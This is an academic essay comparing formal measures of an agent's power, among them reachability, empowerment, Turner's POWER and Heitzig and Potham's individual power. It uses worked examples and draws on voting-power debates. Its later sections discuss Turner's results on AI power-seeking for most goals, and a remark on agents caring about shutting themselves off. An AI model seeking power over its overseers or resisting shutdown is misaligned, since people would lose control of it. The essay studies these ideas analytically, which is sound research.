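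These figures do not yet violate the independence requirement, which concerns only how sets are ranked. If all rewards are independent and have the same distribution, POWER depends only on the number of sure outcomes, so it ranks sets the same way counting does. Foster notes that Arrow's measure can also reduce to counting when every possible preference is equally likely.

Independence fails when some options tend to serve the same goals. Suppose the rewards for the blue car, the red car and the train are each uniform between 0 and 1. The two cars have the same reward with probability 0.9 and independent rewards otherwise, while the train's reward is always independent of both.

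| Set | POWER |
|---|---|
| Train | 0.500 |
| Blue car | 0.500 |
| Train, red car | 0.667 |
| Blue car, red car | 0.517 |

Adding the red car raises POWER ten times as much when the other option is the train as when it is the blue car. The train alone and the blue car alone tie, so adding the red car to both breaks the tie, which independence forbids. Adding an option can also reverse the order. If we add 0.05 to the reward of both cars, the blue car alone beats the train alone by 0.55 to 0.50, but with the red car added to each, the set with the train leads by 0.69 to 0.57. This result matches Pattanaik and Xu's intuition about near-duplicates without using any measure of distance. The similarity of the two cars is part of the goal distribution, so whoever chooses that distribution also decides which options count as similar.

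Arrow needed the probabilities because he wanted a complete ranking. Foster also considers a version without them, in which one set ranks above another only if it is at least as good under every possible preference and better under some. If every preference is possible, a set ranks above the smaller sets it contains and no others.

### What each measure adds

From the crossroads totals, we can work out how much one more sure outcome adds to each measure, if reachability is not discounted.

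| New outcome | Reachability | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0.167 |
| Third | 1 | 0.585 | 0.083 |
| Thirteenth | 1 | 0.115 | 0.005 |

All three measures rank these situations as counting does, so we cannot use Pattanaik and Xu's axioms to choose between the measures. How much each extra option adds matters when we add up power across people. Suppose a transport authority can give one village 16 destinations and the other 1, give both villages 5, or give both 3.

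| Destinations | Total reachability | Total empowerment (bits) | Total POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 1 | 17 | 4.00 | 1.44 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 4.64 | 1.67 |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 3.17 | 1.50 |

The unequal plan ranks first of the three by reachability, second by empowerment and last by POWER. A separate reason for using the logarithm is that it makes independent choices add up. Someone who can choose one of 4 towns and, independently, one of 8 jobs has 32 combinations, or 5 bits, which is the sum of 2 bits for the town and 3 for the job. POWER can never exceed 1 here, so a person who already has many destinations can gain very little from more.

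The beheading at dawn raises all three numbers, though POWER rises only because the uniform distribution assigns rewards to execution in the same way as to any other option. If the distribution always gives execution a lower reward than the other twelve options, execution adds nothing to POWER. Empowerment doesn't use a reward distribution, so it rises by 0.115 bits as long as the agent can tell the thirteenth outcome from the rest. For the same reason, it gives 1 bit both to the choice between the two cars and to the choice between the train and a car. Bervoets and Gravel make a similar criticism of the entropy indices that biologists use for diversity, under which a world divided equally between two species of fly is as diverse as one divided equally between chimpanzees and seahorses.

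Reachability is also an expected best choice, up to a constant factor, when every goal is to reach one particular state and each state is equally likely to be the goal. Reaching one state doesn't achieve the goal of reaching another, so each new sure outcome adds the same amount.

Empowerment does not fit the formula under any goal distribution, as an example with random outcomes shows. Suppose one prize wheel gives red or blue with equal probability, and another gives green or blue with equal probability. Empowerment is 0.5 bits. A third wheel, which gives blue with probability 0.8 and red and green with probability 0.1 each, adds nothing, because its divergence from the best forecast is only about 0.28 bits. Now suppose players can also take a red prize or a green prize outright. Empowerment with these two options and the original two wheels is about 1.17 bits, and adding the third wheel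 raises it to about 1.29. The third wheel therefore adds something to the larger set of options but nothing to the smaller one, which is impossible for an expected best choice.

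## Reliable outcomes and gambles

Most real options, unlike those in the economists' opportunity sets, involve some chance, so a measure of power also needs a rule for trading off certainty against variety. Heitzig and Potham propose, as a minimum condition, that someone who can choose between two certain outcomes should count as more powerful than someone who can choose only between two coin tosses.

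Imagine two travellers. One is at a railway station with two trains, each going to a different town. The other is at a harbour with two ferries. Each ferry serves two towns of its own, and its captain tosses a coin at sea to decide between them. The traveller at the harbour could end up in any of four towns but cannot be sure of reaching any particular one. Under the requirement, the traveller at the station has more power.

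Heitzig and Potham formalise this as an axiom they call reliability preference. An agent's capability for a goal is the probability that it would attain that goal if it pursued it (leaving discounting aside). Under the axiom, power must rise whenever a less attainable goal loses some capability and a more attainable one gains the same amount. For example, an agent's power must rise if its chances of attaining two goals change from 70 and 40 per cent to 80 and 30 per cent and its chances of attaining all others stay the same. This reverses the Pigou–Dalton principle of welfare economics, under which moving income from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement.

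The ferries give their passenger a 50 per cent chance of each of four towns. If we take the whole chance away from two of the towns and give it to the other two, two towns become certain and two become unreachable. By another of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, unreachable goals make no difference, so we have arrived at the traveller with two trains. (The four chances start out equal, while the axiom applies only when one goal is already ahead, but Heitzig and Potham also require power to change continuously, which covers this case.)

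Their measure of individual power is

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta},$$

where $C_g(s)$ is the capability for goal $g$ in state $s$. Several axioms together lead to this formula, and reliability preference is the one that forces the exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) above 1.

### How the measures rank the trains and the ferries

In the table, each town is a possible goal. To calculate POWER, we assume that the towns' rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, and that the traveller stays in the first town reached.

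| Measure | Two trains | Two ferries |
|---|---|---|
| Towns with a positive chance | 2 | 4 |
| Sum of the best chances | 2 | 2 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 1 |
| POWER | 0.667 | 0.617 |
| Individual power, $\zeta = 1$ (bits) | 1 | 1 |
| Individual power, $\zeta = 2$ (bits) | 1 | 0 |

Counting the towns that a traveller might reach gives the wrong order, because it treats the coin toss as a source of power. Adding up the best chances gives a tie in every case the axiom covers, because the axiom compares situations in which one goal's chance rises by exactly as much as another's falls, which leaves the total unchanged. Discounting doesn't break the tie, since every journey takes one step and both totals shrink by the same factor.

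Empowerment also gives a tie, for a different reason. If the ferry passenger picks each ferry half the time, all four towns are equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the ferry leaves 1 bit, so the choice of ferry accounts for the other bit. Empowerment depends only on whether actions can be told apart by their results, and the town where the passenger ends up shows which ferry they took. Salge and colleagues intended empowerment to quantify how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly" influence the world. The passenger can reliably choose between two pairs of towns, but cannot be sure of reaching any particular town. Chance lowers empowerment only when it makes the results of different actions overlap. If both ferries served the same two towns, empowerment would be zero.

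The difference between telling results apart and securing them also matters in less tidy cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random one-step situations with eight actions and five outcomes, treating every outcome as a possible goal. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, and individual power with $\zeta = 1$ averaged 1.228. They then ranked the situations within groups of 50, once by empowerment and once by a quantity that rises with individual power. The rank correlation averaged 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

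Heitzig and Potham's paper contains a possible repair, which subtracts a penalty for the uncertainty that remains once the action is known:

$$\max_{p(a)} \big[\, I(A;S) - (\zeta - 1)\, H(S \mid A) \,\big].$$

The trains still score 1 bit, and the ferries now score $2 - \zeta$, so any $\zeta$ above 1 puts them in the required order. The drawbacks are that somebody has to choose $\zeta$ and that the score can become negative. For example, a passenger who lands at one of $k$ towns at random scores $-(\zeta-1)\log_2 k$.

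POWER ranks the station above the harbour, as required, without a repair. The better of two rewards equals their average plus half the gap between them. The expected average is 1/2 at both the station and the harbour, so only the expected gap matters. The expected gap between the station's two trains is 1/3, which gives $1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3$. A ferry is worth the average of its two towns, so a good town and a bad one on the same route partly cancel out. The expected gap between the ferries is therefore smaller, at 7/30, which gives $1/2 + 7/60 = 37/60$.

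By the same reasoning, the ferries can never have higher POWER than the alternative under a goal distribution that treats all the towns alike. But the two do tie if the traveller always wants to reach exactly one of the four towns, each equally likely. POWER then ranks situations by the sum of the traveller's best chances of reaching each town, which is 2 for both. It therefore meets the requirement under uniform rewards but not under this distribution, although both distributions treat the towns alike.

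### What zeta does

In individual power, a goal that the agent can attain with probability $p$ has weight $p^\zeta$, so it takes $p^{-\zeta}$ such goals to match one goal that it can attain with certainty.

| Chance of success | Goals needed, $\zeta = 1$ | Goals needed, $\zeta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 2.78 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 |

Suppose that instead of two trains, a traveller has four taxis, each of which reaches its own town 60 per cent of the time. With $\zeta = 1$, the taxis score 2.4 before we take the logarithm and the trains score 2. With $\zeta = 2$, the taxis score 1.44 and the trains still score 2. The trains score higher once $\zeta$ exceeds about 1.36. The reliability axiom allows any exponent above 1, so it doesn't settle this comparison. As $\zeta$ approaches 0, the sum approaches the number of goals that the agent has any chance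 of attaining. When $\zeta$ is very large, the sum counts almost only the goals that the agent is certain to attain.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) present an earlier version of the measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They describe an exponent above 1 as a form of risk aversion and compare it to theories of choice in which people give a 50 per cent chance less than half the weight of a certainty. They chose such an exponent so that an AI system designed to increase human power would have an incentive to reduce uncertainty. This design goal is weaker support for a claim about what power is, since people with the same options differ in their attitudes to risk.

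Empowerment and POWER have no exponent, and whether they are higher for the taxis or the trains depends on where a failed journey ends. If it always ends at the same depot, both are higher for the taxis, with empowerment of 1.2 bits against 1 and POWER of 0.68 against 0.667 (drawing the depot's reward like any other). If it ends in one of the other three towns at random, both are higher for the trains, because the taxis' empowerment falls to 0.40 bits and their POWER to 0.64. Individual power is the same in both cases if the four towns are the only goals.

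*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) compares two destinations that an agent can reach with certainty to three that it reaches with probability 23/30, where a failed attempt is equally likely to end at either of the other two. Empowerment is higher for the certain pair, at 1 bit against about 0.57. The paper also considers how well an agent can do on average once it learns a randomly drawn reward function, much as POWER does, and this measure favours the three uncertain destinations. But this second result depends on how the paper scales the rewards. It sets the variance of each reward equal to the number of destinations, so there is more to gain where there are three. The agent can then expect a reward of about 0.80 from the pair and 0.95 from the three. With a variance of 1 in both cases, the certain pair would be slightly ahead, by 0.56 to 0.55. POWER with uniform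 rewards also favours the pair, by 0.667 to 0.663.

### Why 2?

Heitzig and Potham recommend $\zeta = 2$, mainly because of a symmetry. They imagine three people who each face $k$ possible outcomes:

- The first can bring about any of them for certain and scores $\log_2 k$.
- The second gets the same outcome whatever they do and scores 0.
- The third gets each outcome with probability $1/k$ whatever they do and scores $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$.

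The person decides everything in the first case, and chance decides everything in the third. Heitzig and Potham therefore suggest that the third score should be as far below zero as the first is above it, which requires $\zeta = 2$. They add that, with this value, the repaired empowerment formula becomes $I(A;S) - H(S \mid A)$ and individual power is closely related to collision entropy. For a person with no influence, the sum inside the logarithm is then the chance that two independent draws give the same outcome.

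The symmetry argument relies on negative scores, which another axiom rules out. Power could be negative in the 2025 paper, but the later paper requires every state, including the present one, to belong to some possible goal. A person has therefore always attained at least one goal, so the sum is at least 1 and power cannot be negative. If we add the present state as a separate goal, the first person scores $\log_2(k+1)$ and the third, at $\zeta = 2$, scores $\log_2(1 + 1/k)$. Both scores are positive, and no other exponent would restore the symmetry.

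An exponent of 2 also gives some doubtful rankings. The two ferries score 0 bits, the same as a single train. If each ferry served three towns instead of two, the score would be $-0.58$, which would rank their passenger below someone with one train and no choice. Yet the passenger can act on a preference for one group of towns over the other, so POWER ranks the ferries above the single train.

Irrelevant chance events can also look like unreliability. Suppose we record the weather on arrival, which is equally likely to be wet or dry. Each train now leads to one of two outcomes at random, so its formal description matches that of a ferry. If every outcome is a separate goal, individual power falls from 1 bit to 0 at $\zeta = 2$, although the traveller can do exactly what she could before. Only $\zeta = 1$ leaves the score unchanged, and the reliability axiom excludes that value. We could keep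 "being in the left-hand town" as a single goal, whatever the weather, but then somebody has to decide which details matter.

### When breadth matters more

A traveller who will want to go to exactly one of four towns, each equally likely, would do better with the four taxis, which succeed 60 per cent of the time, than with the two trains, which serve the right town 50 per cent of the time. Setting $\zeta = 1$ ranks the taxis first, and setting $\zeta = 2$ ranks them second. Anyone who thinks of power as the overall chance of getting what one turns out to want should therefore prefer $\zeta = 1$, even though it violates the reliability axiom. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, allow $\zeta = 1$ and use it in their simulations.

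They also interpret $C_g^\zeta$ as the probability of some abstract "success" for a person with goal $g$. At $\zeta = 1$, we can take success to mean attaining the goal in a single attempt, and at $\zeta = 2$, attaining it in both of two independent attempts. On this reading, a higher exponent suits people whose plans need the same thing to work repeatedly. A commuter who must get to the office every day has good reason to prefer one reliable train to several unreliable taxis, while a tourist with a free afternoon may not.

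Both preferences have precedents in the ideas behind empowerment. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster, who resolved always to act to increase the total number of choices. It also cites the psychologist Martin Seligman, who argued that people learn to avoid situations in which their actions have random results or none, and that having to stay in them can harm people's mental health. Von Foerster's rule favours the taxis, while Seligman's observation favours the trains. Neither supports the ferries, which add possible destinations without adding choices. Individual power would rank the ferries above the trains only with an exponent below 1.

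Some of the appeal of breadth comes from being able to try again. A traveller with time for three attempts, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, succeeds about 94 per cent of the time. If the model includes those attempts, each capability is 0.94 instead of 0.6, and four such goals score higher than two certain ones even at $\zeta = 2$ (3.5 against 2).

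## Measuring power without knowing the goal

Whether two reliable trains give a traveller more power than four unreliable taxis depends partly on what the traveller will want to do. Often nobody knows this. The designers of a voting system cannot foresee what its members will want in twenty years. Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to protect people's power without having to learn each person's goals, which change over time and are hard to infer. Hence the requirement that a measure of power should be independent of the agent's goals, which can mean three different things:

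- The formula does not mention goals at all. Empowerment satisfies this version.
- The formula covers many possible goals and does not ask which one the agent has. POWER averages over goals, and individual power adds up the agent's capabilities for them.
- The ranking of two situations is the same whatever the agent's goal is. Ranking option sets by containment satisfies this version.

### Seven switches and four rooms

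Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which empowerment favours a situation where a person can attain none of their possible goals. The person stands in a hall with doors to four rooms and a board of seven switches. They want to get into one of the rooms, and the switches affect nothing else. At each of three steps they can try a door, flip a switch or wait, and anyone who enters a room stays there. A robot can either enable the switches and lock the doors, or unlock the doors and disable the switches.

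Nothing happens by chance, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different paths the person can bring about. With working switches, the person can flip any of the seven or leave the board alone, which makes eight possibilities at each step. Over three steps this gives

$$\log_2 8^3 = \log_2 512 = 9 \text{ bits}.$$

With working doors, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hall throughout. That makes $4 \times 3 + 1 = 13$ paths, and

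$$\log_2 13 \approx 3.70 \text{ bits}.$$

A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore lock the doors.

The result also holds under the original formula, which counts only final states. Up to three flips can produce 64 different switch patterns, or 6 bits, while the doors lead to only five final places (including the hall), or 2.32 bits. If we count paths, two switches are enough, because $3^3 = 27$ is more than 13, and a board with 1,023 switches would score 30 bits. Real surroundings contain far more details than people have goals. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, we care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies.

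The switches might turn out to matter, as a defender of empowerment could point out. If somebody were watching the board, for instance, the person could use it to send messages. But empowerment is 9 bits whether the switches control a hospital's heating or nothing at all, so we can't use it to tell a useful board from a useless one. We could repair the formula by recording only the person's location. The board would then score zero and the doors would still score 3.70 bits. But this repair requires knowing that the rooms matter and the switches don't, which is knowledge about goals.

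### Averaging over goals

POWER and individual power rank the doors first only for some choices of goals. In the table, "locations" means that only the person's location matters. "Full states" means that every combination of location and switch pattern is a separate goal or has its own independent, uniformly distributed reward. For POWER, we assume the person can keep acting indefinitely.

| Measure | Switches work | Doors work |
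|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, whole path (bits) | 9 | 3.70 |
| Empowerment, end state (bits) | 6 | 2.32 |
| Individual power, locations (bits) | 0 | 2.32 |
| Individual power, full states (bits) | 6 | 2.32 |
| POWER, locations | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| POWER, full states | at least 0.89 | 0.83 |

With the doors unlocked, the person can get the best of five rewards, which is 5/6 on average. If only location matters, a person behind locked doors gets the hall's reward, which is 1/2 on average. If every switch pattern has its own reward, the person behind locked doors can choose among eight patterns at the first step and keep the best one, which is worth 8/9 on average. Further flips can only improve on this.

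Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER is sensitive to the goal distribution, and their example of a dead end with maximal POWER shows this. A dead end can also have more POWER than a crossroads under less extreme distributions. Suppose that with probability $q$ the traveller wants only to be in the dead end, and that otherwise the rewards are independent and uniform. The dead end's POWER is then $q + (1-q)/2$. A crossroads with two towns, from which the dead end is out of reach, has POWER of $2(1-q)/3$. The dead end has more POWER than this crossroads when $q$ exceeds 1/7, and more than such a crossroads with any number of towns when $q$ exceeds 1/3.

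Turner heard this objection from another participant, habryka, at a talk published on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, under Turner's user name, TurnTrout. Habryka said that averaging over goals is "not a free operation", because it needs a weighting. If we sampled only strange goals that favour being unable to do things, an agent would care about shutting itself off and not about gaining power.

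Turner's answer was the maximum-entropy distribution, which assumes the least about the rewards. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, this is the uniform distribution, applied independently to every state. Turner argued that this distribution is neutral between states, so we need little information about which goals are reasonable. He limited this defence to models with finitely many states, since it is unclear what the maximum-entropy distribution over all utility functions would be. The defence can fail even in a finite model, since giving all full states independent uniform rewards is what ranks the switchboard above the doors.

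A more modest defence appeals to symmetry alone. Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom says that individual power may depend on how many goals the agent can attain and how surely, but not on which goals they are. The formula therefore makes no assumption about which goal the person is likely to have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that it nevertheless gives the same result as treating all goals as equally likely, because individual power equals

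$$\log_2 N + \log_2(\text{average chance of success}),$$

where $N$ is the number of goals on the list and "success" has probability $C_g^\zeta$ for goal $g$. The weights are equal, but someone still has to draw up the list. Both the list of locations and the list of full states cover every state, as Heitzig and Potham require, and treat their members equally, yet they rank the doors and the switches in opposite orders. Heitzig and Potham themselves warn that an AI system could end up with a convenient but inaccurate set of goals.

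We could instead take the weights from data. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow the probabilities in their analysis to reflect how often people pursue each goal, where records exist. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI system could start with equal weights in their formula and replace them with its own estimates as it learns which goals a person is likely to have. Its behavior would then shift from keeping all options open toward helping with one task.

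Weighting goals by how many people have them excludes goals that nobody has, such as a particular pattern of useless switches. But it can hide a loss of power when people adapt to it, as Bob did when the medical schools closed. Suppose that before the closure 60 per cent of students in his country wanted to be doctors and 40 per cent farmers, and that some years later only 5 per cent want to be doctors. The average chance of attaining one's goal has fallen from 100 to 40 per cent by the old frequencies, but only to 95 per cent by the new ones.

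### Voting power and preferences

Political scientists have had a similar dispute over voting power. The Banzhaf measure is the probability that a member's vote decides the outcome when all the others vote yes or no at random. Suppose a federal government needs the consent of at least one of two provinces to pass a law. The measure is 3/4 for the federal government and 1/4 for each province. Critics object that real members have preferences and act on them. If the federal government offers a province almost nothing for its support, a province that cares only about its own gains will accept, since refusing would bring it even less. Napel and Widgrén concluded from an example of this kind that members in the provinces' position have more or less no power.

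Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reject this conclusion. They define power as the ability to affect outcomes and argue that a measure of someone's power must therefore leave out that person's preferences. On this view, power depends only on the game form, which lists the players, their possible actions and the resulting outcomes, but not what anyone wants. The article is also a chapter of Braham (2004), *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*.

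Their main argument is that unwillingness differs from inability. They imagine Robinson Crusoe with a computer on which he can read *Treasure Island* or watch a Wagner opera. He dislikes Wagner and always reads, but he is still able to watch the opera. They compare the opposite view to that of Bruno, a child in a Lewis Carroll story, who says he can learn more if he likes, "but I can't if I don't like". Similarly, the province can refuse the federal government's offer even if it never will. Braham and Holler add that having an ability is different from using it, just as salt is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water.

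They consider whether phobias are an exception. If someone is psychologically incapable of choosing an action, we should remove it from the list of possible actions. This changes the game form, so preferences still play no direct part in measuring power.

In *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (2005), Napel and Widgrén reply that other people respond to what we want, or to what they think we want. What a dictator can buy with oil money depends on what suppliers believe he will do with imported chemicals and machine parts. His preferences therefore help to determine which outcomes he can bring about. Napel and Widgrén also question the distinction Braham and Holler draw between phobias and preferences. One person never takes the lift because of claustrophobia, and another because they strongly prefer to exercise. Since aversion shades gradually into phobia, Napel and Widgrén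 see little reason to remove the lift from the first person's options but not the second's.

Napel and Widgrén's other argument concerns measurement. One situation in which a person could make a difference may be enough to show that they have power, but to say how much they have, we must combine many situations and decide how much each one counts. Napel and Widgrén would give more weight to likelier situations and none to those that could never arise if everyone acted strategically. Judging which situations are likely requires assumptions about preferences. The Banzhaf measure also uses weights, since it treats all combinations of the other members' votes as equally likely.

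The two sides agree on more than the titles of their articles suggest. Napel and Widgrén accept that power concerns the outcomes someone can bring about, not how much that person enjoys them. They also accept that we can ignore a voter's preferences in a general election with fixed party platforms, where those preferences have almost no effect on anyone else's behaviour.

### Hypothetical goals

Braham and Holler's main argument excludes the preferences an agent actually has, but it does not rule out averaging over hypothetical goals. POWER with a fixed goal distribution does not change when the agent's preferences do. Braham and Holler explain power in similar terms, saying that if the agent wanted a certain outcome, it would do something that would bring the outcome about. Capability is a probabilistic version of this idea. Their claim that power depends only on the game form is harder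 to reconcile with POWER, which also needs a goal distribution.

The original objection returns if the goal distribution follows the agent's actual tastes. Suppose we know that Robinson values reading at 1 and the opera at 0. His POWER is then 1, and it stays at 1 if the opera disc breaks, even though he has lost an option. With independent uniform rewards, the same loss lowers his POWER from 2/3 to 1/2. Fitting the weights to what we learn about someone's goals therefore makes POWER less a measure of ability and more a measure of how well that person's wishes are served.

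Napel and Widgrén's point about other people's reactions does carry over. Suppose a borrower might want a loan either to expand a shop or to gamble. The bank lends only to people it expects to invest the money, and it currently expects this borrower to do so. If we vary the borrower's goal and hold the bank's beliefs fixed, both goals are attainable and individual power is 1 bit. If the bank would notice the change of goal, only the shop is attainable and individual power is zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues hold the robot's behaviour fixed when they vary the person's goal. Napel and Widgrén object to this kind of assumption because under it the agent could reach some outcomes only by surprising others. The assumption is reasonable where goals are easy to hide, but it overstates power where they are not.

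In one special case, hypothetical preferences disappear from the result. Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt proposed an index in 1999 that scores voters by how close decisions come to what they want, on average, compared with someone who has no influence. Such an index would count luck as power if it used only actual preferences. As Braham notes, a slave whose wishes always match his master's always gets what he wants. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, calculate the index for random preferences instead. They assume that all voters' preferred positions, the proposal and the status quo are independent and evenly spread over a symmetric space, such as a circle. Every voter is then equally likely to vote yes or no, and the index equals the Banzhaf measure multiplied by a constant that is the same for everyone.

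The simplest space has just two positions, one unit apart. In a committee of three that decides by majority, a member gets their preferred outcome three quarters of the time, and an outsider gets theirs half the time. The average distance from the preferred outcome is therefore 1/4 for the member and 1/2 for the outsider. Membership halves the distance, so the index is 1/2. The Banzhaf measure is also 1/2, because the other two members disagree half the time, which leaves the decision to the third.

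Felsenthal and Machover defend such symmetric assumptions as a way of judging a constitution from behind a "veil of ignorance", John Rawls's phrase for choosing rules without knowing whom they will favour. Preferences change too quickly to build a constitution around them, and they differ from issue to issue. Britain and Spain may be far apart on fishing and close together on something else. Equal weights are then a standard of fairness and not a forecast. But the result depends on the symmetry of the space as well as on the even spread of preferences. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, make the related objection that conclusions drawn from uniform distributions over possible "states of the world" depend heavily on how one divides up those states. The same problem arises when we decide whether each switch pattern is a separate state.

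The dispute over actual preferences continued at a 2011 symposium in London, where Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011) defended their index in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*. Nurmi argues in *Aspects of Power Overlooked by Power Indices* that preference-based indices can sometimes mislead as badly as indices that ignore preferences.

### When every goal gives the same answer

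We can avoid weights by using Foster's ranking without probabilities, which ranks one situation at least as high as another only if it is at least as good for every possible goal. This leaves the doors and the switches unranked if any goal is possible, because somebody who wants a particular switch pattern would prefer the switches. If only locations can be goals, the doors rank higher, since they are better for anyone who wants to enter a room and no worse for anyone who wants to stay in the hall. We still need to know which goals are possible, but not how likely they are.

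With no restriction on goals, this ranking places one set of options above another only if it contains the other, so it leaves many pairs unranked. Suppose each situation lets a traveller choose any town from some set and be certain of reaching it. With four towns in all, the ranking orders 50 of the 105 pairs of non-empty sets. With ten towns it orders about 11 per cent of pairs, and with twenty, fewer than 1 per cent.

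Each version of goal-independence therefore has a different drawback. Empowerment can compare any two situations without information about goals, but it counts influence that nobody has any use for. POWER and individual power can leave out such influence, but only after someone has chosen the goals and, for POWER, their probabilities. Requiring agreement among all goals removes the need for probabilities but leaves most pairs of situations unranked. As a compromise, Turner and colleagues look for rankings that hold for most goal distributions, if not all.

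## Rankings of power that hold for most goals

As a compromise, Turner and colleagues give up on measuring power with a single number and leave some pairs unranked. Their result depends on what "most" means when there are infinitely many possible goals.

### Counting relabelled goals

Nobody can leave an island village. Residents of a nearby port can stay there or sail to a city, from which nobody returns. If the rewards for the three places are independent and uniform, the port has more POWER than the village. But a goal distribution that favours the village can reverse this order. Suppose that with probability 1/2 a person wants only to be in the village, and that otherwise the rewards are independent and uniform as before. The village then has more POWER than the port.

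Turner and colleagues ask what happens when we shuffle the same rewards among the states, which is called a permutation. Applying every permutation to a goal distribution gives a family of distributions called its orbit. In this example the orbit has three members, which differ only in the state they favour.

| Favoured place | POWER in the village | POWER in the port |
|---|---|---|
| Village | 0.75 | 0.33 |
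| Port | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| City | 0.25 | 0.83 |

Turner and colleagues compare the next step to a vote, in which each member of the orbit counts once. Here the port wins by two to one. In general, a state $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$ "for most" distributions if, for every goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ in some broad class, such as all those with bounded rewards,

$$\#\{\mathcal{D}' : \mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(s) > \mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(s')\} \;\ge\; \#\{\mathcal{D}' : \mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(s) < \mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(s')\},$$

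where $\mathcal{D}'$ runs through the orbit of $\mathcal{D}$. The word "most" is generous, because an even split is enough and ties don't count. On the other hand, the condition must hold for every orbit. Some distributions, such as independent uniform rewards, stay the same under every permutation. A symmetric distribution of this kind is the only member of its orbit, so it decides the vote alone.

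Their Proposition 6.6 can establish such a ranking without calculating POWER. It describes each option by the discounted time the agent would spend in each state, and keeps only the options that are strictly best for some reward function. The options at $s$ contain a copy of those at $s'$ if, by swapping pairs of states, we can turn every remaining option at $s'$ into one available at $s$. In that case $s$ has at least as much POWER for most distributions, at every discount rate. A villager's only option is to stay in the village forever. Swapping the village and the port turns this into staying in the port forever, which port residents can do. They can also sail to the city, which is best for some goals, so the reverse ranking does not hold.

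Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the steps of the proof. Take any distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that puts the village ahead, and swap the rewards of the village and the port to get $\mathcal{D}'$. By staying put, residents of the port now do as well as villagers did before. The villagers now get only what residents of the port could have had by staying. Therefore

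$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(\text{port}) \ge \mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(\text{village}) > \mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(\text{port}) \ge \mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(\text{village}).$$

In the first two rows of the table, these numbers are 0.83, 0.75, 0.33 and 0.25. Every vote for the village thus has a matching vote for the port. Repeating the swap undoes it, so no two votes for the village have the same match, and the port gets at least as many votes as the village.

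This argument avoids choosing a goal distribution, but it still gives every member of an orbit equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members may be more likely than others in practice. People who grew up on the island may well want to stay there, and the two-to-one ratio does not measure how many do. The ratio can also be much larger. If the port has ships to $k$ cities and a person wants to be in exactly one place, the ratio is $k+1$ to one in the port's favor. Turner proves a more general result, in which the proportion grows with the amount of power at stake.

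The need for an exact copy is a more practical limitation, and Turner and colleagues say the required symmetries are hard to satisfy. Even a crossroads with roads to two towns does not contain a copy of a dead end, because the traveller first spends a step at the crossroads. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a second result for a discount rate of 1, where only the agent's long-run behaviour matters. This result applies to the crossroads because we can swap the dead end with either town.

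Unfortunately, so does the board of seven useless switches. If every combination of location and switch pattern is a separate state, unlocked doors let a person settle in any of five states, while working switches let a person settle in any of 128. Any five of the 128 can serve as a copy of the five that the doors make available, so the switches rank above the doors for most goal distributions. Each goal that favours a room has relabelled versions that favour a switch pattern instead, and those versions count equally even if nobody would ever have such a goal.

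### Pairs and chains

According to another footnote in the paper, these results hold only for one pair of states at a time. Suppose we add a second port with ships to two cities of its own, making six places in all: the village, the first port and its city, and the second port and its two cities. If a person wants to be in exactly one of these places, the orbit has six members, one for each place.

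The first port beats the village by two votes to one, and the second port beats the first by three to two. Yet no member of the orbit ranks the village below the first port and the first port below the second, because the person can reach the desired place from only one of the three starting points and the other two always tie at zero. So the first port usually gives more power than the village, and the second port usually gives more than the first, but the three are not usually in that order. The same can happen in elections, where the majority that prefers one candidate to a second may consist of different people from the majority that prefers the second to a third.

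### More POWER but optimal less often

A state can have more POWER and still be the worse choice for most goals. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019) gives an example about choosing a school. College leads to either of two careers. Trade school leads to a third career or to college. Assume that only the careers carry rewards, that these rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, and that the discount rate is so close to 1 that a short delay barely reduces a reward's value.

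A trade-school student can still enter any of the three careers and so has POWER of about 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three rewards. A college student can enter only two and has POWER of about 2/3. But for two thirds of goals the best career requires college, and going there directly is quicker, so trade school is the best first step for only a third of goals. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an abstract environment with the same POWER values, where the action that leads to higher POWER is optimal with probability 1/3.

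The two comparisons differ because POWER depends on how much reward is gained or lost. If the trade is the best career, skipping trade school lowers the reward by 1/4 on average, which is the expected gap between the best and second-best of three uniform rewards. The trade is best for one goal in three, so this loss contributes $1/3 \times 1/4 = 1/12$ to the average, exactly the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. For the other goals, going to trade school first only delays the reward slightly. Turner and colleagues compare this distinction to the one between a mean and a median.

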